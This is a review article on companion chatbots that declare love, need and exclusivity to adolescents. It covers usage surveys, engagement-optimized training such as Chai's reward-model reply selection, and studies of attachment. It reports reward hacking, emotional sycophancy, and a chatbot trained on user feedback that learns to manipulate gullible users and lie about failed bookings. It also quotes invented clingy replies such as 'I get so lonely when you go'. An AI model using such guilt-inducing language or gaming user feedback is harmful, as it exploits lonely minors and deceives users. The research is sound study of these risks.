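# Companion chatbots that express love, need and exclusivity, and their effect on vulnerable adolescents

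## Companion chatbots and their adolescent users

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker built it for that. It answers at any hour, keeps up a character and often talks about its relationship with the user. Three invented messages mark out the language at issue:

- "I love you. Talking to you is the best part of my day."
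- "Please don't log off yet. I don't know what I'd do without you."
- "Nobody else understands you the way I do."

A chatbot expresses love when it says it feels affection for the user, as in "I love you." It expresses need when it says it depends on the user or will suffer without them, as when it pleads with the user not to log off. It expresses exclusivity when it presents the bond as unique, or as a reason to put other people second, as in "Nobody else understands you."

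A single message can express love, need and exclusivity at once ("I love you, you're the only one who gets me, please stay"), but each puts the user in a different position. A chatbot that simply says it loves the user offers affection and asks for nothing back. An expression of need gives the user a responsibility, because closing the app becomes a small unkindness if the chatbot will suffer. An expression of exclusivity ranks the chatbot above other people in the user's life, such as friends, parents or a counsellor. A developer could remove one kind and keep another, for example by deleting every plea against logging off but leaving "I love you" in place. Evidence about one kind also does not automatically apply to the others.

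Much warm chatbot language does not express love, need or exclusivity. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) generated a sample conversation in which a chatbot comforts a pupil whose classmates ignored their ideas, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens". They call this a relational style, meaning first-person, affectionate wording that implies a relationship. Their comparison conversation gives similar advice in a transparent style, which is supportive but states openly that an AI has no feelings. Both conversations came from the same general-purpose model, GPT-4.5, so the difference in warmth came from the instructions.

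### Language models and personas

Almost every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what is likely to come next. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes the language these programs produce as a product of statistics that imitates human talk capably but has no human understanding or experience behind it.

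A persona is the character that the model has instructions to play, with a name, a history and a manner. Mechanically it is just more text. Before the user types anything, the app supplies a description: say, that the chatbot is Kai, a shy guitarist who is devoted to the user. With each new message the app sends the model that description, the recent conversation and the user's latest words. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. If Kai is devoted and the user writes that it is bedtime, a likely continuation of the story is that Kai is sorry to see them go. Nobody has to script the line. (Developers also adjust their models after the initial training, in some cases to lengthen conversations.)

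Dedicated companion apps are built around a persona. Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz offer large collections of characters, many of them written by other users. Replika gives each user one companion to name and shape over time. Robb and Mann (2025) note in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* that some companion platforms set a minimum age of 18 but rely on users to state their own age, and that Character.AI was then marketing itself to children as young as 13. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025, after the fieldwork for most of the surveys below.

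General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have a plainer default persona, and people use them mostly for tasks. But a teenager can ask ChatGPT to play a girlfriend, or confide in it every day about what went wrong. Kim and colleagues count such use as companionship. JCOTS goes further and argues that the distinction between companion products and general chatbots is not meaningful for policy, since the risks come from the underlying model and from design features that both can share. That position is reasonable for assessing harm but a poor basis for counting companion users, because counting everyone who has a personal chat with any chatbot would include most adolescents.

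Some products fall in between, such as My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat added in 2023 to its messaging app, where teenagers were already talking to their friends. Within months of the launch, *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 Belgian adolescents in five secondary schools and found that 69.8% had sent My AI at least one message.

### How many adolescents use them

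Most of the figures in circulation come from four American surveys. Robb and Mann ran theirs for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media and recommends that no one under 18 use companion chatbots. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, published theirs in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* summarizes the main results of their survey.

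| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Having used an "AI companion" at least once | 72% |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | "Ever" using any AI chatbot | 64% |
| Laird and colleagues | 1,030 pupils in grades 9–12, about the 2024–25 school year | The pupil *or a friend* talking with AI as a friend or companion; the same for a romantic relationship | 42%; 19% |
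| Florida Atlantic University | 3,466 teenagers aged 13–17 | Having used a conversational chatbot at least once or twice | 60.2% |

The top two rows cannot both be right if they measure what they appear to. Companion users are a subset of chatbot users, yet the figure for companion users is eight points higher. Pew's margin of error, 3.3 points, is too small to explain the gap. Timing doesn't explain it either, because Pew asked later in the year, when use had presumably grown. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, since a teenager who tried Character.AI once and gave up has "used" a companion but might well deny that they "ever use" chatbots.

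More of it probably comes from the word "companion". Robb and Mann showed respondents a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters". It named Character.AI and Replika, added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too, and then excluded homework helpers and other tools that just answer questions. Education Week (2025) reports that Robb has since wondered whether some teenagers confused companions with the language models that power them, but still thinks the true number is likely to be large.

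So the 72% is best read as the share who have ever had something like a personal or playful chat with an AI. In the same survey, 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% did so daily. A third used them for social purposes, such as practising conversation (18%) or emotional support (12%). Only 9% described a companion as a friend or best friend, and 8% used one for romance or flirting. Among those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with their real friends than with the AI, and 6% spent more time with the AI.

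Pew's figures are similar. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which drew on the same autumn 2025 survey, found that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Only 9% used Character.AI, a dedicated companion app, compared with 59% for ChatGPT. Character.AI was more popular in poorer homes, with 14% of teenagers in households with incomes under $75,000 using it, compared with 7% in households above that level. Both surveys, despite their different definitions, put the share of adolescents who turned to a chatbot for emotional support in 2025 at about one in eight. That estimate is much firmer than "three quarters", and it still represents a large number of adolescents.

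The figures from the Center for Democracy & Technology look far higher because Laird and colleagues asked whether pupils *or a friend of theirs* had talked with AI in these ways, so one enthusiastic user can lead everyone who knows about it to answer yes. As a rough calculation, suppose 9% of teenagers treat a chatbot as a friend, each pupil can answer for five friends as well as for themselves, and friends' habits are independent of one another. The share answering yes would then be 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43%, close to the 42% the survey found. The match is partly luck. The same calculation for romance, starting from 8%, gives 39%, twice the 19% that pupils reported, perhaps because teenagers are less likely to tell their friends about it. But it is enough to show that 42% is compatible with a personal rate in single figures. Later accounts of the survey tend to leave out the mention of friends.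 Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, for instance, gives the 42% and 19% as shares of adolescents who had themselves used chatbots for friendship and romance.

A newspaper story also misreported the Hinduja and Patchin study. In *5 reasons young teens are at risk from conversational AI*, published in the South African paper The Mercury, Madwantsi reported that 60.1% use chatbots for friendship and more than a third for romantic companionship. The university's account gives those percentages only for teenagers who had used a chatbot, who were 60.2% of the sample. Among all teenagers in the sample, about 36% used chatbots for friendship and at least 20% for romance. The story also refers to "young teens", but the study covered ages 13 to 17 and found no meaningful age difference in use. It did find that 13-year-olds reported several kinds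 of harmful experience more often than older teenagers, including pressure to reveal secrets.

Even after correction, 36% is four times Robb and Mann's 9%, and no reporting error explains this gap. The most likely cause is again a difference in what teenagers were agreeing to. Naming friendship as one reason for using a chatbot is a weaker claim than describing the chatbot as "a friend or best friend". People who quote a single percentage for "teenagers with AI friends" usually don't say which of the two they mean.

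Newer surveys suggest that personal use has spread since 2025, though none repeats an earlier question exactly. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 8% of all the children surveyed, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Only 5% said they would go to a chatbot first about their feelings. Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. According to a 404 Media report quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), a Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people around the world found that 33% said they *had* an AI companion, a stronger claim than having tried one. In the same study, about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

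### What adolescents type

All of these figures depend on what young people choose to tell pollsters. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what 3,363 American minors typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025, using keyboard data from a parental-monitoring app called Aura. The dataset had 42,355 entries, each covering one child's use of one app on one day. A language model sorted the text into themes, and the team checked its sorting against that of human coders.

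Ordinary tool use appeared on 62% of these app-days, sexual role-play on 15%, romantic role-play on 8% and friend-like conversation on 6%. A single day could fall under several themes. Sexual and romantic role-play were relatively more common among younger users and on the companion and role-play apps, though ChatGPT appeared under every theme because so many children used it. Children also typed more on role-play days than on homework days.

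These figures are shares of days, so they cannot be compared with the survey percentages, and a few heavy users strongly affect them. The median child used AI apps on 4 days of the study, while the most active used them on 247. Families who install monitoring software may also be atypical. The most important limitation for this subject is that the keyboard recorded only the child's side of each conversation. Neither Maheux and colleagues nor the surveys measured how often a chatbot told an adolescent that it loved them, needed them or understood them as nobody else could. The closest figure comes from Hinduja and Patchin's study, in which 23% of users said they had felt manipulated or pressured by a chatbot, but they could have felt this for many reasons other than expressions of affection.

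### Which ages the evidence covers

"Adolescent" here means a person aged 10 to 17. The main surveys start at 13, which is also the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots, but children start using them earlier. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one, including more than a third of 9-year-olds. Experiments on this younger group are rare. Kim and colleagues' participants were 11 to 15, and 58% had already used a companion app, but the researchers recruited families through an online research platform, so this is not a national estimate.

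Much of the research on how people bond with chatbots covers adults, and JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited. Researchers can use findings from adults to decide what to look for in a 14-year-old, but not to determine how strong an effect will be. Statistics on "youth" often cover both minors and adults. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 19.2% of American youth had sought mental health advice from chatbots in 2025, but the sample mixes adolescents with young adults. Pew's closest figure for 13- to 17-year-olds alone is 12%, the share who had sought emotional support or advice.

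## Why chatbots produce declarations of attachment

A language model can produce "I love you" without special instruction because models train on large amounts of fiction, film scripts and song lyrics, including novels and fan fiction, where the sentence is common. They also learn how romantic scenes usually unfold, with one character confiding, the other comforting, and one of them eventually declaring their feelings. Whatever a developer or user adds afterwards makes such a declaration more or less likely.

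### From human writing to a reply

Some developers train their chatbots on additional fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, built a chatbot from GPT-J, a small open model. The company found that further training on ordinary conversations made the chatbot's replies "bland and uninteresting", so it used novels instead. Characters in novels declare their feelings more readily than people do in ordinary chat, so training on novels probably made declarations more common before any tuning for engagement, though the paper does not count them.

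The persona then narrows the range of likely replies, as it did for Kai at bedtime. On many apps, the user who writes a character also writes its opening line, and a line that has Kai blushing at the door makes a declaration more likely. Developers also train models to stay in character. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators mildly challenged each character to see whether it kept to its instructions, and the violation rate fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions. This consistency is useful when the character is a pirate or a detective, but the same training presumably also makes a devoted girlfriend character stay in its role more consistently.

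Models also copy the tone of the conversation so far. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the program that scored replies during training, so using them could not raise a reply's score, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the model was imitating and amplifying the style of earlier messages. If affection works the same way, which they did not test, each affectionate message makes another more likely, and a declaration of attachment can develop without either side clearly starting it.

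Emotional messages from users also contribute to chatbots' declarations of attachment. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree and flatter, although it studied Reddit posts rather than companion chats. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a companion chatbot called Alaric that was in a romantic relationship with one participant. Alaric tended to respond with emotional support and expressions of care, which may have reinforced the participant's reliance on it.

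Most developers also tune their models on human ratings. As Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, explain, a common method is to train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, and then to train the chatbot to produce replies that this second model scores highly. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

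If raters choose the warmer of two replies 60 times out of 100, the warmer reply scores about 0.4 points higher. Training then pushes the chatbot towards that small advantage in every conversation, even if nobody told the raters to favour affection. *Position* (2026) objects that such ratings usually cover a single session, so they favour what soothes the user now over what helps in the long run.

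### Selecting replies for engagement

Chai Research replaced paid raters with the behaviour of its own users. The method in the 2023 paper has four steps:

1. Collect old conversations, cut off after each chatbot reply, and record how many messages the user sent afterwards.
2. Label a reply 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, any answer counts. K = 2 worked better.
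3. Train a small model, the reward model, to predict that label from roughly the last 200 words of the conversation.
4. When a user writes, have the chatbot draft N replies, score each with the reward model and send only the highest-scoring one. Chai used N = 4.

The reward model therefore estimates the probability that the user will keep talking. Chai Research had plenty of data to train it on. The company reported serving over 70 million replies a day, which yielded about 6 million conversation endings and 14 million requests for a different reply.

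Irvine and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning users to versions of the chatbot. In one test, a reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened the average conversation by 51%. A separate 30-day test on new users compared three things the reward model could predict. The changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
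|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 13%. The table also shows that the replies that lengthen a conversation are not always the ones that bring users back a month later. Chai cared most about retention, which it called its "north star metric", and used conversation length as an easier-to-measure proxy.

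An example with invented numbers shows how a clingy reply can win. A user writes, "It's late, I should sleep." The chatbot drafts four replies:

| Draft | Predicted chance that the user answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| "Goodnight! Sleep well." | 0.20 |
| "Sleep well. I love talking to you." | 0.35 |
| "Okay! What are you doing tomorrow?" | 0.45 |
| "Already? I get so lonely when you go. Do you even like me?" | 0.60 |

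The app sends the last message, which the reward model scored highest because users in this invented history usually replied to similar messages. Many may have replied out of guilt, but every reply is labeled 1 whatever the reason.

Selection can also make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose that 10% of drafts at bedtime are clingy and that the app always picks a clingy draft if there is one. Without selection, 10% of users who say goodnight get a clingy reply. With four drafts, the chance that at least one is clingy is 1 − 0.9⁴, so 34% of users get one. With sixteen drafts, 81% do. Chai tried sixteen, which lengthened conversations further, but kept to four because of cost and delay. Retraining can compound the effect. According to *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023), the company frequently retrained its language model on recent conversations, which would include the replies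 that had been selected. If that raised the share of clingy drafts to 20%, four drafts would produce a clingy reply 59% of the time.

This shows only that the method can favour clinginess. Irvine and colleagues did not examine what the winning replies said, and the model they used is very old. A later Chai press release, carried by the broadcaster WFMJ, lists newer techniques that train the chatbot itself on preference signals, and again presents day-30 retention as a selling point.

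### When users' reactions become the reward

Meta's general assistant provides better evidence about wording. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji. They trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this prediction carried, and tested them on real users. The version with the most weight received 28% more hearts than the version with none. Its tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. One reply that the reward model scored highly ended with "know you're loved".

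The same version also began saying goodbye too much. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, for example with "Bye! Sending Love!", when nobody was leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. A reward for continued conversation would be expected to have the opposite effect. Training on user reactions therefore doesn't inevitably make a chatbot clingy, because the result depends on which reaction the company counts.

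Nie and colleagues, on Meta's character team, tried a signal close to Chai's, the probability that a user would answer within ten minutes. They judged this and similar signals too easy to game to train on directly, and used them only to help choose training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Engagement was still the stated goal, and seven of the eight versions released after launch increased it. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, but the paper does not measure expressions of love or need.

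Averages like these can hide what happens to a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. One language model played the chatbot, and another supplied the thumbs up or down that a user might give. In the therapy setting, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs. The researchers gave some "gameable" users backgrounds that implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. These users rewarded encouragement, while the others were independent and rewarded sound advice.

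After training, the chatbot encouraged the gameable users and advised the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gameable. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest reward, and clues in the text were enough to tell them apart. This happened even when the researchers left out the statement that the gameable users were gullible. With 2% gameable users, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations worked better in some settings but backfired in a booking task. There, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of booking at all.

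Williams and colleagues decided in advance how the gameable users would react, and they did not study companion chatbots or expressions of love, so their experiment cannot show how many such people exist. But it does show why a small group matters. If some lonely adolescents respond to pleas that other users ignore, training could produce a chatbot that pleads mainly with them, and the company's overall statistics would barely change.

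Later research on real users supports part of the premise. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average, so people do sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them. It is still unknown whether training on those ratings has taught a deployed chatbot to single out such users. None of the experiments in this section reports results for minors separately.

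### Memory, unprompted messages and payment

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, distinguishes companions from assistants by their lasting character and continuing relationship with the user. Memory makes both possible. The app saves facts from old conversations and inserts the relevant ones into the text it sends to the model, so "I love you" can become "I love you, and I hope the maths test went better this time". Once the saved notes record the chatbot and the user as a couple, every new conversation starts from there, even if the user only wants help with homework. Users notice when the chatbot's memory fails, and *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes remembering things for the chatbot as emotional labour.

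Companion apps can start conversations with unprompted messages. A timer can trigger a fixed text or have the model write something based on the persona and the saved notes, such as "I was just thinking about you." One participant in the interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described a companion that occasionally sent a few unprompted messages. Such messages have commercial value. Chai defines retention as the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30, so a new user who answers a single notification that day counts as retained.

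Message limits connect affection to payment more directly. If an app gives away a fixed number of messages a day and charges for more, a user who runs out in the middle of a tender scene has a strong reason to pay. Under a flat subscription, each extra message uses computing power but brings in no extra revenue. The company then gains most from users who renew every month, and a chatbot that seems to miss its user may also encourage renewal.

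Chai Research explicitly links its chatbots to its business. Its *Applied Research* says that only better AI increases "metrics such as monetization and engagement". In early 2025 the podcast Latent Space reported that the company had 1.4 million daily users and more than $22 million in revenue. Users' conversations can also be worth money. The blogger Markus Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that Character.AI's bankruptcy drew a $10 million bid covering both the app and the record of users' past conversations.

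### Telling the causes apart

When a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that it loves them, critics tend to blame the company's design and companies tend to point to the user's role-play. Training is a further possibility, and each explanation predicts something different:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company wrote the behaviour in | Hidden instructions, persona templates, notification texts or rating guidelines that call for affection | Declarations continue at the same rate after the company removes the instruction |
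| Training rewarded it | Versions that differ only in their reward produce declarations at different rates, or the reward model scores affectionate drafts above plain ones | The rate is the same before and after tuning |
| The user's role-play elicited it | In full transcripts, the user brings up romance first | The chatbot declares its love to test accounts that discuss only homework |

Transcripts alone seldom show why a chatbot declares attachment. GovTech's *Washington May Push AI Companies to Add Mental Health Safeguards* quotes Alexis Hiniker, a researcher at the University of Washington, who says chatbots share "personal information" of their own to make users open up, which she describes as operators using psychology to keep people engaged. She may be right, but a chatbot could also invent such confidences simply because it was trained on a lot of fiction. Han and colleagues' comparison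 is much stronger evidence of cause, because their versions differed only in the reward. No companion company has published an equivalent test for expressions of love, need or exclusivity. The keyboard data on American minors covers only the child's side of the conversation, so it can't show who declared love first.

The causes can also combine. A researcher with access to a company's models could test every combination of a plain or devoted persona, a neutral or affectionate user, and a model before or after engagement tuning, and count the declarations in each. Some test users would have to write like lonely teenagers, because Williams and colleagues' chatbot behaved well with nearly everyone else. The study would also have to distinguish the adolescent from the person who wrote the persona. On apps with shared characters, these are often strangers, so the adolescent may have done nothing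 to elicit the declarations.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that companies should be judged by whether they recognize and reduce the risk of attachment, not by whether they intended it, because attachment is a predictable result of optimizing for warmth and continued use. That is a sensible standard for responsibility, but a company that accepts it still has to find the cause. Deleting a line from the hidden instructions will do little if the reward model keeps scoring clingy drafts highest.

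## Expressions of love

A chatbot's message must claim a feeling for the user to count as an expression of love. Both "I love you" and "I missed you today" count, whether the chatbot speaks as itself or as its persona. "I love that idea" does not count, because the feeling is for the idea.

Many friendly lines fail that test. Politeness ("Lovely to hear from you") is conventional, and hardly anyone takes it as a report of feeling. Empathy ("that sounds hard") describes the user's situation, which a chatbot can do accurately without feeling anything. Commitment ("I'm here for you") promises availability, which an app that runs all night can more or less provide. Commitment is also part of the relational style that Kim and colleagues tested on 11- to 15-year-olds, so their results don't automatically apply to "I love you".

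Role-play is harder to classify. If a girl and a chatbot write a story in which a knight declares his love to a queen, the declaration isn't addressed to the girl. But many users of companion apps play themselves, and then the persona's "you" refers to the user. Classification therefore depends on whom "you" refers to, which can change partway through, for instance when the girl drops the queen's part to say that her own day was awful and the knight replies that he loves her.

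### Why people respond to it

In an invented exchange, Maya, who is 15, finds out that her friends have started a group chat without her. She tells Kai, the devoted guitarist persona she has been talking to for two weeks. Kai replies that it used to eat lunch alone at school, that being left out by people you trust hurts more than a fight, and that it loves her. Maya writes back that this is the third time it has happened and that she hasn't told anyone. She adds, "love you too".

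People tend to like those who like them. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, describes an experiment in which researchers paired students for a conversation and told one student in each pair that the other liked or disliked them. Students who thought their partner liked them were warmer and more agreeable, and shared more about themselves. The belief alone changed their behavior, so Kai's lack of feelings need not weaken the effect on Maya.

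An adolescent whose chatbot says it loves her is probably already inclined to believe it. According to the psychologist David Kenny, the correlation between two people's liking for each other is only 0.12 among strangers and rises to 0.52 among long-term acquaintances. Yet people strongly assume that those they like also like them. With other humans, they often find out when they are wrong, as when the other person doesn't call back, but a chatbot with a devoted persona keeps confirming the assumption.

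The timing of the declaration may also matter. In another study that JoVE describes, people felt more attracted to partners whose opinion of them improved than to those who had liked them all along. If that carries over to chatbots, one that warms up over two weeks will have more effect than one that declares its love in the first minute. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, which summarizes a paper by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas, instead emphasizes steady affirmation and the low risk of rejection. That may better describe what draws someone like Maya, who has just been rejected.

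Kai's made-up story about eating lunch alone still invites Maya to answer with a confidence of her own. In 1973 the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen as people move from safe topics to private ones. One person's confidence invites a similar one from the other, and each weighs what they are likely to gain and lose before going further. Between humans a confidence is a sign of trust partly because the listener might laugh at it or pass it on, but Kai's story carries no such risk.

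*Self-disclosure and liking* (1994), a review that pooled earlier studies, found three links:

- People who disclose intimate things tend to be more popular with others.
- People disclose more to those they already like.
- People come to like those to whom they have disclosed something.

The last of these is the most troubling here because it hardly depends on Kai. Maya may grow fonder of Kai simply because she told it her secret. The first is less certain, since some later experiments found that similarity to the listener increased liking but the depth of the disclosure did not. Confiding in a chatbot also doesn't always feel good. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, Shekhar and Mabaso (2026) describe an analysis of 33,696 posts and screenshots from a Replika forum, in which deep self-disclosure was associated with fear rather than comfort, particularly when the chatbot seemed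 to think for itself.

Disclosure brings people closer only if the listener responds well. The psychologists Harry Reis, Margaret Clark and John Holmes called this quality "perceived partner responsiveness", which *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) summarizes as responses that communicate understanding, validation and caring. Kai's reply contains all three. It identifies what hurt, treats the hurt as reasonable and says "I love you". Without the first two, the declaration would have been much easier to dismiss. One participant quoted in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) described a chatbot that remarked on their low mood and offered to keep listening until they were ready to talk, and took this as a sign that it genuinely cared. Another said, "he really likes me, and I really like him too."

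These theories were about people, but a 2000 paper by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to desktop computers. Participants rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as though sparing its feelings, although they knew it had none. Nass and Moon called such behaviour mindless, meaning that a few human-like cues trigger a social habit before the person considers whether it fits. Maya's "love you too" may be partly this kind of habit, because leaving "I love you" unanswered feels rude.

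Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo offered a different account in 2007, based on anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. They argued that people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes easily to mind, when they want to predict or control something, and when they lack social connection. People who lack company look for it, so they more readily see minds in things that might provide it. Maya has just lost some company, and Kai writes like a person, which brings human explanations to mind.

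If the response is mindless, Maya would answer in much the same way on a good day as on a bad one, and would not need to believe anything about Kai's inner life. On Epley's account, however, she should respond more strongly on the day her friends exclude her and be more willing to think that Kai means it.

### What chatbots wrote in real conversations

Chu and colleagues examined whether chatbots provide these cues. They collected images that users posted between January 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit forums about companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI and Chai. Of these, 39,554 showed conversations with chatbots. An image-reading model converted them to text with about 90% accuracy. A second program, trained on Reddit comments, scored each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions, including love and optimism. The main analysis covers the 17,822 conversations in which the user scored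 above 0.5 on at least one emotion.

On average, the chatbots expressed more love, optimism and joy than users did, and less anger and disgust. The differences were small, and largest for love and optimism. The chatbots also mirrored their users. Whichever of the eight emotions dominated a user's message was more likely than chance to dominate the chatbot's next reply. When a user's expression of an emotion spiked, the chatbot's expression of it rose above its average for the conversation.

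The mirroring was loose, however. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.18 across all pairs of messages and 0.23 after emotional spikes. The chatbots also answered sad messages with more optimism and less joy, as a kind friend might, rather than simply copying the sadness. Chu and colleagues were more worried about the replies to harmful messages. The chatbots played along or flirted in 60–70% of replies to sexual or violent messages, though the model that sorted these replies agreed with human coders only 61% of the time. The team calls this emotional sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot validates whatever the user feels.

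The result for love has limitations. The emotion program measured the tone of a message, so "I love your drawing" could score highly without being an expression of love in the sense used here. Role-play and romance were the two most common themes, so some of the affection was between characters. People also tend to post screenshots of conversations they find striking. The forums' members appeared younger than those of forums about human relationships, but the researchers inferred this from the other forums the members used and did not identify minors. The researchers argue that the pattern resembles the way people form intimate bonds, but they analysed only text and did not ask any users whether they felt closer to the chatbot afterwards.

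### A trial that varied the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run between April and June 2025 with 2,028 British adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. All of them used Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how strongly its replies encouraged a relationship.

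They could have done this with a written persona, but a participant can talk a model out of a persona. Instead they altered the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers while it works. From thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, the team trained a further list of numbers, v, called a steering vector. At one layer of the model they then replaced the internal state h with

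h + λv

where λ is the dose. Adding v makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. Each participant received one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal. At 1 it joked, showed emotion, claimed experiences of its own, confided in the user and expressed investment in the relationship. The trial therefore tested a bundle of behaviours and cannot isolate the effect of "I love you".

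The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 points |
| Found it likeable | +5.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
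| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Felt sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relied on it | +2.7 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Saw it more as a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

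All point scores are on scales of 0 to 100. The cold doses were colder than most chatbots, so a user would probably notice smaller differences between two products on the market. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and placed the typical 2025 model at a dose of about 0.28.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because excessive emotion from a machine puts people off. A moderately warm assistant could therefore create more attachment than a very effusive one. But these participants had not chosen a romantic companion, and people who have may want more emotion.

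In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, their sense of being understood declined and their sadness at the end of each week grew. Both changes were steeper with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern familiar from addiction research. However, the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at an ending, which weakens the evidence for that interpretation.

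The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness had risen or fallen, and 23% liked the chatbot less while feeling sadder about losing it. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version rather than a cold one, one more would show this pattern. Among people who had both a warm version and emotional conversations, the estimate was one more in every 11. These figures call for caution because the sorting used only the direction of each trend, so a very slight change could put someone in this group.

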